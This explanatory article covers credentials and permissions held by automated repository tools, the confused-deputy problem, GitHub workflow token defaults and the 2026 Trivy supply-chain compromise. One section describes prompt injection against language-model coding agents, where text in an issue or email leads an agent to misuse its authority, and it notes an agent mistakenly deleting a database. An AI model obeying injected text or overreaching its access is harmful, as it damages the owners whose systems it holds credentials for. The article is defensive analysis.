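# The permissions of automated agents with access to repositories and systems

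## How a tool comes to hold authority over code and systems

Automated agents in software development are programs that read, change, test and release code without a person at every step. Many are simple, such as a bot that updates libraries, a scanner that searches code for known weaknesses, or a build job that packages a program and copies it to a server. In newer tools called coding agents, a language model reads files, edits code, runs commands and calls outside services over many steps. All these tools need credentials, because the systems they work on reject requests from unknown parties. The credentials save their owners a great deal of work, but they also determine how much harm can follow when someone steals them, someone tricks the tool, or the tool makes a mistake.

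A repository stores a project's files and the history of changes to them. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts repositories for individuals and companies. A developer who wants to change a shared repository usually opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before one of them merges it into the main version. A workflow is an automated job that the platform runs when something happens in the repository, such as the arrival of a pull request. Software identifies itself with a token, a string that gives its permissions to anyone who presents it, even someone who stole it. A token's scope is the set of resources and operations it applies to. A service account is an account used only by software.

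### One library update, by hand and by machine

Suppose an online shop's code uses an outside library to handle dates, and the library's maintainers release a fix. A developer who does the update by hand logs in with her own account, changes the version number in the file that lists the libraries, and opens a pull request. A workflow runs the tests. A colleague reads the library's changelog, sees nothing alarming, approves the change and merges it. Both people have used their own logins and looked at the change before it reaches the main version.

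Dependabot, GitHub's own update bot, can detect an outdated library and open a pull request to update it. According to GitHub's *About Dependabot version updates*, a person still checks the tests, reads the changelog and release notes, and merges the change. The bot therefore needs to read the list of libraries, write to a branch (a side copy of the code that holds a change until it is merged) and open a pull request. It doesn't need to write to the main version.

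A team that receives such pull requests every day may want to automate how it handles them, and GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions* offers sample workflows that run on GitHub's Actions service. One sample approves every pull request that Dependabot opens, which requires permission to write to pull requests. Another merges small "patch" updates of one named library, which also requires permission to write to the repository's contents, including its code. If a team uses both, those updates can be merged without anyone reading the changelog or deciding to merge them. Failing tests block a merge only if an administrator has turned on a separate rule requiring tests to pass, which GitHub recommends.

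The same guide gives an example of a routine job that needs a stronger credential. Some repositories use a merge queue, a waiting line for approved changes. The token that GitHub issues to each workflow job cannot add a pull request to that queue, so GitHub tells users to substitute a personal access token or a GitHub App token that has permission to merge. The substitute may give access to more than one repository and remain valid for months after the job ends.

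Renovate's *Security and Permissions* lists what the standard app for Renovate, a comparable bot from the company Mend, can read and write: code, pull requests, issues, checks, commit statuses and workflows. Each permission has a sensible reason. The bot writes code to create branches, keeps its dashboard of pending updates in an issue, and edits workflow files because they name outside components whose versions also go out of date. But workflow files also determine what the platform runs and which credentials it gives the job, so a tool that can edit them can change much more than a version number. Mend also offers Forking Renovate, which proposes changes from its own copy of the repository. This edition requests only read access to the code and no workflow permission, so most of the job can be done without write access to the original repository's code.

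### The credentials on offer

The crudest way to connect a tool is to run it under a developer's login. A slightly better way is to give it a personal access token, which a user creates in place of a password, with some choice of scope. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two types. Classic tokens can access every repository their owner can, while fine-grained tokens can be limited to selected repositories and particular operations. A GitHub App is a registered program that receives permissions from repository owners and can act under its own name. GitHub also creates a new token for each workflow job. Cloud providers offer roles, which are named sets of permissions over servers, storage and databases that a program takes on for a limited period.

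| Means of access | Acts as | Reach | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed developer login | The developer | Everything the developer can do | Until someone changes the password or closes the account |
| Personal access token, classic | The developer | Every repository the developer can reach, within broad scopes | No compulsory expiry |
| Personal access token, fine-grained | The developer | One owner's repositories, or a selection of them | A chosen date; organisations cap it at 366 days by default |
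| GitHub App | The app's own bot | Repositories that the owner selects at installation | One hour for each token; no fixed end for the installation |
| Per-job workflow token | An app that GitHub installs in the repository | One repository | The end of the job, and at most 6 hours on GitHub's own machines |
| Cloud role | The role | Whatever the role's policy lists | Often hours for each credential; no fixed end for the role |

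The one-hour token lifetime in the GitHub App's row can mislead, because the App's operator holds a private key with which it can obtain a new token at any time. The operator therefore has standing access, which stays valid whether or not any task needs it. GitHub counts it as an advantage that an App keeps working after the person who installed it leaves the organisation, and it is one for a company that depends on the tool. But it also means that an employee's departure, which ends many other kinds of access, does not end the App's access.

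Some teams still create an ordinary GitHub account for their bot, with a username and password that somebody has to manage. A GitHub App's bot has no password, so nobody can sign in as it. GitHub's *About apps* warns against sharing a personal account as a bot and against running a whole team's script on one person's token. Renovate's *GitHub and GitHub Enterprise Server* suggests using an App instead of the user's own account. A tool that acts under a developer's identity also causes a problem after an incident, because the log shows the developer's name beside everything the tool did.

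### Least privilege, and why practice drifts from it

Security engineers judge these arrangements against the eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). One of them, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also reduces the number of programs that someone has to examine when investigating possible misuse. Another, separation of privilege, holds that a lock with two keys held by different people is more secure than a lock with one, because no single accident or deception is enough to open it. The library update made by hand had this protection. A workflow that automatically approves the bot's pull requests still records an approval, but nobody has made a second judgement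 about the change.

Tools tend to hold far more permissions than their tasks require, even though few engineers dispute the principle of least privilege. One cause is that an organisation would rather install one bot for all its repositories than configure a separate one in each. GitHub recommends Apps for work that spans several repositories, because a workflow can access only the resources in its own repository. However, an App's permissions apply to every repository in the installation. If an organisation lets a bot edit workflow files because a few repositories need it, the bot can edit those files wherever it is installed.

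A tool can also gain permissions after it is installed. In February 2025 Aikido, a security company, extended the permissions of an app that writes fixes for weaknesses in code. The app gained write access to workflows, so it could repair them too, and read access to checks and the record of workflow runs. For existing customers, the old permissions rightly stayed in place until they confirmed the change. For new customers, the app had the wider permissions from the start, whether or not they wanted their workflows repaired.

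Broad permissions are also easier to grant. To create a fine-grained token, a user must choose an owner, the repositories and the individual permissions, and an organisation may also require an administrator's approval. According to GitHub, such a token cannot yet do some things, such as work with several organisations at once or call the interface for automated checks. A classic token avoids most of these steps and limits, but its scopes are coarse. The "repo" scope, which covers private repositories, allows both reading and changing code. GitHub gives the example of an outside program connected through OAuth (a standard by which users let a program act for them) that only needs to read a repository but must request this scope, which also lets it edit the contents and settings.

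In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) compare what a coding assistant can do with what its task requires. With a classic token of "repo" scope, an assistant connected through GitHub's standard interface for agents can use about 40 operations, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository requires two read-only operations in that repository. The permissions a tool holds beyond those its task requires are called over-privilege.

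Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mistake that refuses access comes to light quickly, while one that allows it may go unnoticed in normal use. A tool with too few permissions fails with an error message, and somebody fixes it within the day, but a tool with too many works normally, so nobody notices the excess. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of several clouds in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held. The exact number deserves little weight because it is a vendor's figure, reported second-hand, and covers cloud accounts rather than repository bots, but it is consistent with excess permissions going unnoticed. GitHub removes personal access tokens that nobody has used for a year, but this doesn't address tokens that are used every night for only a twentieth of their scope.

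Finally, more people can use a tool than the owner of its credential intended. A bot that responds to pull requests or comments will respond to anyone who can write one, unless someone restricts it. A GitHub App acting on behalf of a user can do only what both the App and the user are permitted to do, but when it acts under its own name, only the App's permissions count. Someone with read-only access to a repository can then ask the App to change it, and GitHub will accept the change from the App. Only the App's own code can check whether that person was entitled to ask.

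### The compiler that overwrote the accounts

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has legitimate authority and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about a decade earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the language in a file in SYSX, so the company gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for his debugging output. When the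 compiler asked to write to that file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler held a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds fault with each. The compiler cannot refuse to write to all files outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It cannot refuse to write to everything in SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access to it. Checking for the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the company added the licence. In Hardy's view, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's rights, and had no way to specify which one a given request relied on.

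Tymshare's engineers let a program switch between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and things other than files turned out to need protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and permit its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one, and the file's name alone would not be enough to open it.

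*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) uses two Unix commands to show two ways a tool can get its authority. The copy command "cp" receives two file names as text. Because the user might name any file, "cp" has to run with the user's authority over the entire file system. The command "cat" can make the same copy with its input and output redirected, but here the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to "cat". It needs no other authority for the task, though on ordinary systems it still runs with all of the user's authority. Most tools with repository access work like "cp". They receive a request in words and act on it with all the authority their token grants.

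### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro also distinguish permission from authority. A permission is an operation that a platform has formally granted to an identity, such as writing to one repository. Authority is everything a program can bring about, including through other programs it can trigger. A program may therefore be able to do more than its list of permissions shows. In their example, Alice may read a certain file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although his permissions have not changed.

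On GitHub, two tokens with the same permission can carry different authority. Suppose that the online shop's repository has a workflow that publishes the website whenever the main version changes, and that the repository's rules let a bot write to that version directly. If the bot uses a personal access token with write access to the code, the token gives it no permission on the web server. But the bot's change starts the workflow, which has the server's credentials and publishes the change. If the bot uses the per-job workflow token instead, its change doesn't start the publishing workflow. GitHub starts no new workflow in response to what a job does with that token, except for two kinds of event that exist for starting workflows deliberately. GitHub's stated purpose is to prevent accidental loops, but the restriction also narrows the token's authority.

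Miller and Shapiro remark that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean either least permission or least authority, and that the two differ greatly. For a tool in a repository full of workflows, only limiting its authority offers any protection. Authority is also much harder to check than permission, because it depends on what every other program within the tool's reach will do.

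### When the tool is a language-model agent

A library bot follows a procedure that its programmers wrote. It reads text by strangers, such as the changelog it copies into a pull request, but that text cannot alter the procedure unless the bot has an ordinary bug. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's model instead turns a goal in ordinary language into a plan, picks tools from their descriptions, reads the results, and revises the plan as it goes. The agent's owner therefore cannot list the required operations in advance. If one task needs read access to a single repository and the next needs to write code, a fixed set of permissions wide enough for both will exceed what either requires.

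The text an agent reads can also change what it does. A language model receives both its instructions and its material as text, so it may treat a sentence in the material as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues note that a single service can be both the target of an agent's actions and a source of untrusted content. They give the example of an email inbox, and the same is true of an issue tracker that outsiders can write to.

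An instruction such as "Fix the failing build" does not settle whether the agent may edit a workflow file, delete the failing test, or use a password it finds in a configuration file. A human colleague would fill most of these gaps from habit and some sense of whom to ask. Tymshare's compiler wrote only the files that someone had named. With an agent, one party may make the request, the model chooses the action, the surrounding program holds the credentials, and a service elsewhere carries out the action with little to go on except a valid token.

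Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, conclude that an agent should not have a dangerous operation available until the task calls for it. An agent summarising one email does not need the operations that send, forward or delete mail. If those operations are available while it reads a hostile message, the only defence is for the model to refuse to misuse them. Iyer and Babu call language-model agents confused deputies "by construction". This is right for injected instructions, which let someone without authority use the agent's. But they also list a hallucinated plan and a single misstep as triggers, and in those cases no one else has gained the use of the agent's authority. These are different kinds of failure and need different remedies.

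### Theft, misdirection and mistake

In a theft, someone copies the credential and uses it without the tool. If the library bot's token leaks from a log file, the thief can do anything the token's scope allows, and the bot's own rule about merging only patch updates doesn't limit them. Short token lifetimes are a good defence because an expired token is useless. They offer little protection if an App's private key is stolen, since the thief can use the key to obtain new tokens.

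In misdirection, the tool keeps its valid token but uses it for someone who could not have acted directly, such as the Tymshare user or an attacker who injects an instruction. Token expiry helps very little because the tool obtains a current token whenever it needs one. The risk depends more on who can send the tool instructions, whether it checks each request against the requester's own permissions, and which operations it can perform while reading outside text. Misdirection can also lead to theft if the attacker gets the tool to reveal its token.

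Automated tools can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. A bot might merge an update that passes every test but breaks the checkout page, or an agent might misread its task and delete the wrong database. Keeping the token secret would not prevent this, and neither would checking who made the request, since it came from the right person. The damage depends on the blast radius, which is the set of resources that one credential or agent could harm, and on whether a destructive step needs a second key that the tool does not hold.

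## What GitHub's workflow token shows about defaults

The token that GitHub creates for each workflow job covers only one repository, but what the job can do there depends on the token's permissions. In the service's early years, nearly all workflow authors left the permissions at GitHub's default, which allowed a job to change the repository's code.

### From the event to the expired token

Suppose a contributor opens a pull request in the online shop's repository. GitHub looks for workflow files that list pull requests among their triggers and runs each job in those files on a separate machine. Before each job begins, GitHub issues a token for it. The token's permissions start from a default that administrators can set for a repository or a whole organisation. A permissions block in the workflow file replaces that default, either for the whole workflow or for a single job. If the pull request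 comes from a fork, a copy of the repository under someone else's account, GitHub normally reduces any write permission to read. The job's steps run one after another with the same token, which stops working when the job finishes.

Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, count 16 kinds of content that these permissions cover, from code to security alerts. Their main example is a job that checks the formatting of text files in a pull request and posts its findings there. Its permissions block has three lines:

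```
permissions:
  contents: read
  pull-requests: write
```

The first line opens the block, which replaces the default permissions. GitHub sets any unlisted permission to "none", so this job can't publish a package or edit an issue. The second line lets the job download the repository's files but not change them. The third lets it read, comment on, approve, edit or close pull requests. A block can also grant write access for every permission with the shorthand "write-all".

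The job has three steps, and only the last one needs to write to pull requests. The first downloads the code and the second lists the files that changed. GitHub sets permissions per job, not per step, so all three can write. Many steps run components that outsiders maintain. In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, the component in the second step, so that it printed credentials into workflow logs. The compromise affected an estimated 23,000 repositories. A developer can put each step in its own job with its own permissions, but jobs don't share files by default, so this makes the workflow harder to write and maintain.

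### Pull requests from strangers

Anyone can fork a public repository and propose a change, including a change to the test scripts that its workflows run. GitHub therefore gives an ordinary "pull_request" job from a fork a read-only token and withholds the repository's secrets, which are passwords and keys that the owner has stored for workflows. The rule is sensible, but a read-only token also prevents some harmless work, such as greeting a new contributor, labeling the proposal or posting a comment on it.

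The "pull_request_target" trigger exists for such jobs. GitHub takes the workflow file from the target repository instead of the fork, so the owner decides what the job does, even though the outsider triggers it. As of July 2025, according to GitHub's *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, the job received a token with read and write permission even when the pull request came from a public fork. The job can also use the repository's secrets. This is reasonably safe while the job only handles the proposal as data, such as by labeling it. If the job downloads and runs the proposed code, it becomes a confused deputy, because the outsider's code runs with the owner's credentials.

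*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) describes projects that met the same need in another way. They wanted to run Chromatic, a service that gathers feedback on user interfaces, on proposals from forks. Chromatic needs a token. GitHub offered a setting that shared secrets with forks, but it shared all of them. To avoid exposing their other secrets, the projects deliberately wrote the Chromatic token into the workflow file in plain text, where anyone could read it, following Chromatic's own documentation.

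Secrets can matter more than the workflow token, because a personal access token stored as a secret may reach many repositories, as the one in the Trivy compromise did. Koishybayev and colleagues also found that every step in a job could read all the secrets passed to that job, including those meant for other steps. GitHub told them that this was intentional and that it planned to restrict the access later.

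### Where the 99.8% comes from

Parkinson and colleagues wrote in 2026 that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows "were over-privileged", but did not say when this was measured. Moazen and colleagues cite the same figure as alarming evidence. The figure comes from a study that Koishybayev and colleagues presented in August 2022, using repositories drawn from events between 2019 and July 2021.

The researchers had no complete list of repositories with workflows, so they searched a public archive of GitHub events for activity by the bot account that workflows use. This gave them 326,410 repository names. After they removed forks and repositories without workflow files, 213,854 repositories remained, with 447,238 workflows. Only 900 workflows had a permissions block, and 62% of those limited the token to reading. The researchers counted the 99.8% without a block as over-privileged because the default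 allowed writing.

The researchers did not measure whether any of these workflows needed to write. Some certainly did, since the sample included only repositories where a workflow had changed something or used GitHub's API. The researchers also couldn't tell from the files whether an administrator had switched the default to read-only in the settings. The 99.8% figure therefore overstates the share of workflows with permissions they didn't need.

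Workflow authors could not write a permissions block until GitHub (2021) introduced it in April of that year, about three months before the last events in the sample. The study is good evidence that hardly anyone adopted the new option quickly. It also shows that GitHub had a choice about the default, since GitLab, a competing platform, gave its workflow jobs no write access to the code unless a developer set up a key for it.

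### After the default changed

In February 2023 GitHub (2023) called its old default "too permissive" and made read-only the default for new enterprises, new organisations outside an enterprise and new personal repositories. Existing ones kept their settings. A new repository in an organisation inherits the organisation's default, so an organisation that has allowed writing since 2020 can still create repositories whose jobs can write. When GitHub later released a tool that recommends minimum permissions, it acknowledged that many workflows still had a write-all token they did not need.

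GitHub may have exempted existing repositories because it had already seen that a stricter default could break workflows. In March 2021 it made the token read-only for workflows started by Dependabot, to protect repositories from malicious libraries. After receiving many comments about the effect on their workflows, GitHub let users override the restriction with the permissions block that October (GitHub, 2021).

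Huang and Lin, in *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, compared two versions of the same 18,938 workflows from popular, active projects. In December 2022, 84.7% had no permissions block and so depended on their repository's default. By September 2024, the share had fallen to 74.9%. All the projects dated from before 2023, so GitHub's new default did not apply to them automatically, and the improvement came from people editing their workflow files.

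For the current version of their paper, Moazen and colleagues collected 12,915 jobs from popular repositories in October 2026 and classed 46.3% as over-privileged. This figure can't be compared directly with the 99.8%, because they used a different test. They looked up which permissions each outside component requires, and counted a job as over-privileged if any step would hold a permission that only another step needed. By this test, even the job with the careful three-line block is over-privileged.

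They also ran 39 jobs that this test had already flagged and watched which permissions each step used. In 38 of them, at least one step left a permission unused. But many of the unused permissions only allowed reading what anyone can read in a public repository. Excluding those permissions, the number of jobs fell to 14. A more worrying result came from 42 over-privileged jobs in 20 popular repositories, where an average of six steps per job had write access and one needed it.

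### Tokens without an end date

A workflow token expires automatically, but many other tokens last until somebody revokes them. Help Net Security's *99% of repository access tokens never expire* summarises a November 2026 report by the company BlueFlag Security. Of the repository tokens BlueFlag measured, 99% had no expiry date, 84% allowed code changes, and 47% were still active after more than 90 days without use. Non-human identities with access to repositories outnumbered human developers eight to one. AI agents often worked under developer or service accounts, and 68% of those accounts had administrator permissions.

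BlueFlag sells software for managing this kind of access, so it benefits from alarming figures. *BlueFlag Security adds controls for AI agents working under developer identities* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes new controls that the company released after the report. BlueFlag pooled data from several organisations, but the summary omits how many there were and how BlueFlag chose them, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general. The ratio of eight to one also counts every access token as an identity, so a developer who creates five tokens for five scripts adds five to the non-human side. The 99% can hardly include the workflow tokens discussed above, which all expire, so it must mostly describe credentials that people create once and store.

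Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, searched a snapshot of 224 million public repositories and, in July 2026, tested the credentials it found. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that 543,699 still worked and that half of those had been public for more than two years. They belong to many kinds of service, so they don't confirm BlueFlag's figures, but a one-year expiry would have disabled most of them without any action from their owners.

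### What an unused permission proves

According to BlueFlag, the average developer had not used 61% of the permissions granted to them. Unused permissions enlarge the blast radius, but not all of them are surplus, because some necessary tasks are rare. A token used to restore a backup, withdraw a faulty release or replace a leaked key may go unused for a year before it is needed.

A token that has gone unused for 90 days may still be needed. If a recovery token is needed once a year on average, at random times, the chance that nobody has used it in the past 90 days is e^(−90/365), or about 78%. An auditor would have to watch for about three years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one use. BlueFlag's 47% therefore combines forgotten tokens with rarely needed ones, in unknown proportions.

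Moazen and colleagues met the same problem on a small scale. They compared the permissions that components used in test runs with those that another tool, COSSETER, had worked out from the components' source code. In ten cases, COSSETER listed a permission that the component had not used. The researchers read the code and found that in six cases, all involving one component, the permission was never needed because the component used a separate token. In the other four, the component needed the permission only in some circumstances. One component, for instance, opens a pull request only if the job has changed files. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate, but observing the runs alone would not have distinguished these two groups.

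Removing a permission by mistake also does more harm to recovery jobs than to daily ones, because the error may go unnoticed until the outage that the recovery job was meant to end. The job's owner should therefore rehearse the recovery after removing any permission.

Smith (2026) reports in *GitHub Gives Enterprises a Full Count of Who Holds the Keys* that companies on GitHub's enterprise service have been able to export an inventory of their keys and tokens since September 2026. Security staff can use it to find tokens that are idle, grant broad access or never expire, and then ask what each one is for. If nobody can name a task that needs the token, there is a good case for revoking it.

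Even a rare need seldom justifies standing access. The online shop could put its rollback procedure in a workflow that a person starts by hand, and grant write permission only in that job's block. The token would exist only for the few minutes of the rollback, so there would be no token to steal in the months between. The shop would still have to control who can start or edit the workflow. The workflow would not run if GitHub were down, so the shop also needs a credential created in advance, which it can keep where none of its everyday tools can reach it.

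## The Trivy scanner: one token for a whole organisation

Trivy is an open-source scanner that searches software for known vulnerabilities, unsafe settings and passwords left in files. The security company Aqua Security maintains it. In March 2026 an attacker took control of a service account that Aqua used for its open-source projects, and published versions of Trivy that stole credentials from the people who ran them. One of the stolen credentials was a key to the European Commission's cloud accounts.

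### The maintainer's token and the users' secrets

Many teams scan their software just before release because they can still stop a faulty version. So the scan often runs in the same workflow that builds and publishes the software. That workflow may hold a password for the registry where the team keeps its container images (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run) and a cloud key for installing the new version on a server. Trivy needs neither to examine files on a disk. But Koishybayev and colleagues found that every step in a job can read the secrets passed to that job, so the scanner can read them too.

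GitHub users can run Trivy through trivy-action, a ready-made workflow component. A second component, setup-trivy, installs the scanner. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 GitHub workflows refer to trivy-action. Anyone who can change that component can run code in those workflows without having permissions in any of their repositories.

Aqua's service account, aqua-bot, published releases and did routine jobs across the company's open-source repositories. Proulx, of Boost Security, found aqua-bot's personal access token in at least 33 workflows. The attacker, acting as aqua-bot, later published releases in two repositories, opened a pull request in a third and deleted a public discussion. Proulx inferred from these actions that the token's scope was the whole organisation.

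Someone with the token could do more than those permissions directly allowed. When someone adds a new version tag to Trivy's repository, a release workflow starts, logs in to three image registries and loads the private key that Aqua uses to sign some of its packages. An attacker with the token didn't need the registry passwords to publish a false version, because the workflow would supply them.

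### A rotation that took several days

The attacker stole the token in late February through a workflow that outsiders could trigger with a pull request. Proulx dates the theft to 27 February, while Sharma (2026), in *Trivy Compromised a Second Time*, dates it to 28 February and attributes it to an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. Boost Security's scanning tool had flagged the workflow three months earlier. On 28 February the attacker made Trivy's repository private and deleted years of releases.

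Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials, issuing new ones and revoking the old. Boost Security first reported that aqua-bot's token had never been rotated. Proulx later corrected the article, crediting the researcher Adnan Khan with the evidence. A scheduled job that used the token had failed six times in a row from the morning of 28 February, then worked again on the evening of 1 March. This is what one would expect if somebody had revoked the old token and taken about 36 hours to replace it.

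The rotation failed because Aqua did not revoke all the credentials at the same time. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), an advisory from Trivy's maintainers, reports that the rotation took a few days. It raises the possibility that an attacker who still had one working token used it to steal the replacements during that time. Proulx left open how the attacker got back in. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) attributes the renewed access to credentials that were still valid, without naming them. The incomplete rotation is therefore well established, but which credential Aqua missed is not.

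### The tags that moved on 19 March

A version tag such as 0.34.2 is a label that points to one commit, a saved state of a repository's files. Microsoft (2026) explains that anyone who can push to a repository can normally move an existing tag to another commit. A workflow that uses trivy-action 0.34.2 runs whichever commit the tag points to at that moment. On 19 March the attacker moved nearly all of trivy-action's tags to malicious commits, so users received the malicious code without updating anything.

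The advisory on GitHub lists four sets of malicious versions:

| Component | What the attacker published or changed | How long users could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy itself | A false version 0.69.4 | About 3 hours on 19 March |
| trivy-action | 76 of 77 version tags | About 12 hours from 19 March |
| setup-trivy | All 7 version tags | About 4 hours on 19 March |
| Trivy images on Docker Hub, a public registry | False versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | About 10 hours from 22 March |

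Sources differ slightly on how many trivy-action tags the attacker altered. Proulx gives 75 of 76, Sharma lists 75, and Aqua uses both totals on the same page. All three agree that version 0.35.0 was the only one the attacker did not alter.

The malicious code collected credentials, sent them to the attacker and then ran the normal scan, so the job finished with the output its owner expected. On GitHub's own machines, it could take the secrets that the workflow referred to. Microsoft observed it searching much more widely on machines that organisations ran themselves, looking for cloud keys, database passwords and private network settings. On those machines, the scanner had access to any credential that an administrator or an earlier job had left unprotected from it.

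Aqua removed the malicious versions within hours, but the attacker returned on 22 March, published the two false images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. According to the advisory, the attacker pushed the images straight to Docker Hub with a separately stolen credential, so closing every route through GitHub would not have prevented this.

### How many public projects lost secrets

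Few of the workflows that refer to trivy-action lost anything valuable. StepSecurity, the company that published Sharma's account, examined 767 public repositories that used the two components and had more than 100 stars (GitHub users' marks of approval). Sharma reports that 45 of them, or about 6%, ran a compromised version on 19 or 20 March. In five of these, the affected job had access to secrets that the owner had added, including cloud credentials and registry tokens.

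The other 40 still exposed their workflow tokens, which expire when the job ends. The count leaves out private repositories, as well as projects that ran the Trivy program without either component. Companies often keep the code that installs their software in private repositories, so five in 767 may be well below the rate among companies. The Commission's case also shows that the number of victims is a poor measure of the harm, because a single key can give access to many systems.

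### The European Commission's cloud key

The Commission hosts many of its public websites on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, reports that the Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy, received through its normal software updates. On 19 March the attacker obtained an AWS key with management rights over other Commission accounts. CERT-EU has high confidence that the key leaked through Trivy, because the dates match, the malicious code searched for such keys, and the Commission was using an affected version.

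On the same day, the attacker searched for more secrets and created a new access key for an existing user, apparently to avoid detection. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, about possible misuse of Amazon's interfaces and an unusual amount of network traffic. On 25 March, the Commission secured the stolen key and disabled the new ones. The stolen key had remained usable for six days, although the malicious trivy-action that probably helped to steal it was available for only about 12 hours.

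By then the attacker had copied about 91.7 GB of compressed data (340 GB uncompressed). The extortion group ShinyHunters published it on 28 March. The data included names, usernames, email addresses and nearly 52,000 files of outgoing email. Most of these were automated notices with little content, but some were replies to undeliverable messages and may have contained text that members of the public had submitted.

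The data came from websites of up to 71 clients of the hosting service, 42 of them within the Commission and at least 29 elsewhere in the EU's institutions. The attacker did not alter any website or take one offline, and CERT-EU found no sign that the attacker had moved into the Commission's other accounts. But the key had management rights over several accounts, so it allowed more damage than is known to have occurred. CERT-EU doesn't explain why a scanner had access to such a key.

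### Locking a version, or pinning a commit

GitHub lets publishers stop their tags from moving. GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025) announced the feature in October, five months before the attack. When a publisher turns it on, GitHub locks each new release's tag to one commit and prevents changes to the attached files. Aqua turned it on for trivy-action on 4 March, shortly before publishing version 0.35.0.

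According to the maintainers' advisory, this lock saved version 0.35.0. Aqua Security gives the same reason in one passage, but says in another that tag 0.35.0 already pointed to the commit from which the attacker built the malicious versions, and that changing it might have drawn attention to the newest release. Both explanations may be correct. The lock would probably have held, but neither account records a failed attempt to move the tag, so the attacker may never have tested it.

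The lock didn't protect the older tags, because it covers only releases published after the publisher turns it on. It also doesn't prevent someone with a stolen credential from publishing a new version. Aqua had turned it on for Trivy itself on 3 March, and the attacker still published the false version 0.69.4. The attacker may even have used the lock, since GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious trivy-action tags. Aqua suspects that the attacker moved the tags first and then published locked releases. The badge means only that a release can no longer change, so it can appear on a release that was already malicious when GitHub locked it.

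Locking also makes mistakes harder to repair. GitHub's *Immutable releases* explains that a publisher who deletes a locked release can't reuse its tag name. So when Aqua cleaned up trivy-action, it had to republish the old versions under new names with a "v" in front. Anyone who wanted one of those versions had to edit their workflows, and three versions were still missing when the advisory was last revised on 30 March.

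Users can protect themselves without waiting for the publisher, by naming a commit in their workflow instead of a tag. Developers call this pinning. These two lines request the same version of trivy-action:

```
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@0.35.0
uses: aquasecurity/trivy-action@57a97c7e7821a5776cebc9bb87c984fa69cba8f1
```

The long string in the lower line is the commit's identifier, which Git computes from the commit's contents and history. If an attacker changes the code, Git gives the new commit a different identifier, and the workflow continues to run the old commit.

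Pinning protected most users who did it, but a pinned component can load unpinned ones. Until 9 April 2025, trivy-action referred to setup-trivy by a tag. Users who had pinned an earlier commit of trivy-action got a safe copy of it, but that copy fetched the malicious setup-trivy if it ran during the four hours when the malicious version was available.

The main drawback of pinning is that security fixes arrive more slowly. A pinned workflow keeps running the old commit, with any vulnerabilities in it, until somebody changes the identifier. Teams often leave this to an update bot, which can move the pin to a malicious commit. Sharma found that in the open-source project k8gb, the update bot Renovate had opened a pull request to move the pin to one of the malicious commits, and the project's workflow ran that commit. Renovate was working as intended, since the tag had moved and the pin no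 longer matched it.

A team could tell its bot to wait a few days before proposing a new commit. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious trivy-action, which Aqua removed after 12 hours. The bot would have to start counting when it first saw the change, because the attacker had copied the dates of the original commits. The wait would also delay urgent fixes, so somebody must be able to skip it. Aqua's commercial products take in changes from the open-source version after a similar delay and a security review. The company found no sign that the attack had affected these products, though it also credits their separate build systems and credentials.

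The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had allowed its projects to use components from publishers that GitHub marks as verified creators. According to its *Trivy Security Incident* (2026), it took the blunter measure of disabling all of these components while it investigated. It warned that builds might fail and that projects might have to request approval for individual components. Verification confirms who owns a publisher's account, so it offers little protection when an attacker is using that account.

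### Cloud credentials for a single job

A team can avoid storing a cloud key. GitHub can give a job a signed statement that identifies its repository, branch and workflow. The job presents the statement to the cloud provider, which checks the signature and compares the details with a rule the account's owner has written. If the details match, the provider issues credentials for one role, often valid for an hour, and the next job has to request its own.

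If the leaked key was one that the Commission's workflows used, a one-hour credential in its place would have expired on 19 March, the day of the theft and five days before the first alert. But expiry alone might not have been enough, because the attacker created a new access key that same day. Someone whose one-hour credential lets them create keys can keep their access until somebody notices. The role therefore also must not allow creating users or keys. CERT-EU recommends limiting workflow credentials to the permissions they need, and suggests organisation-wide rules that block sensitive operations.

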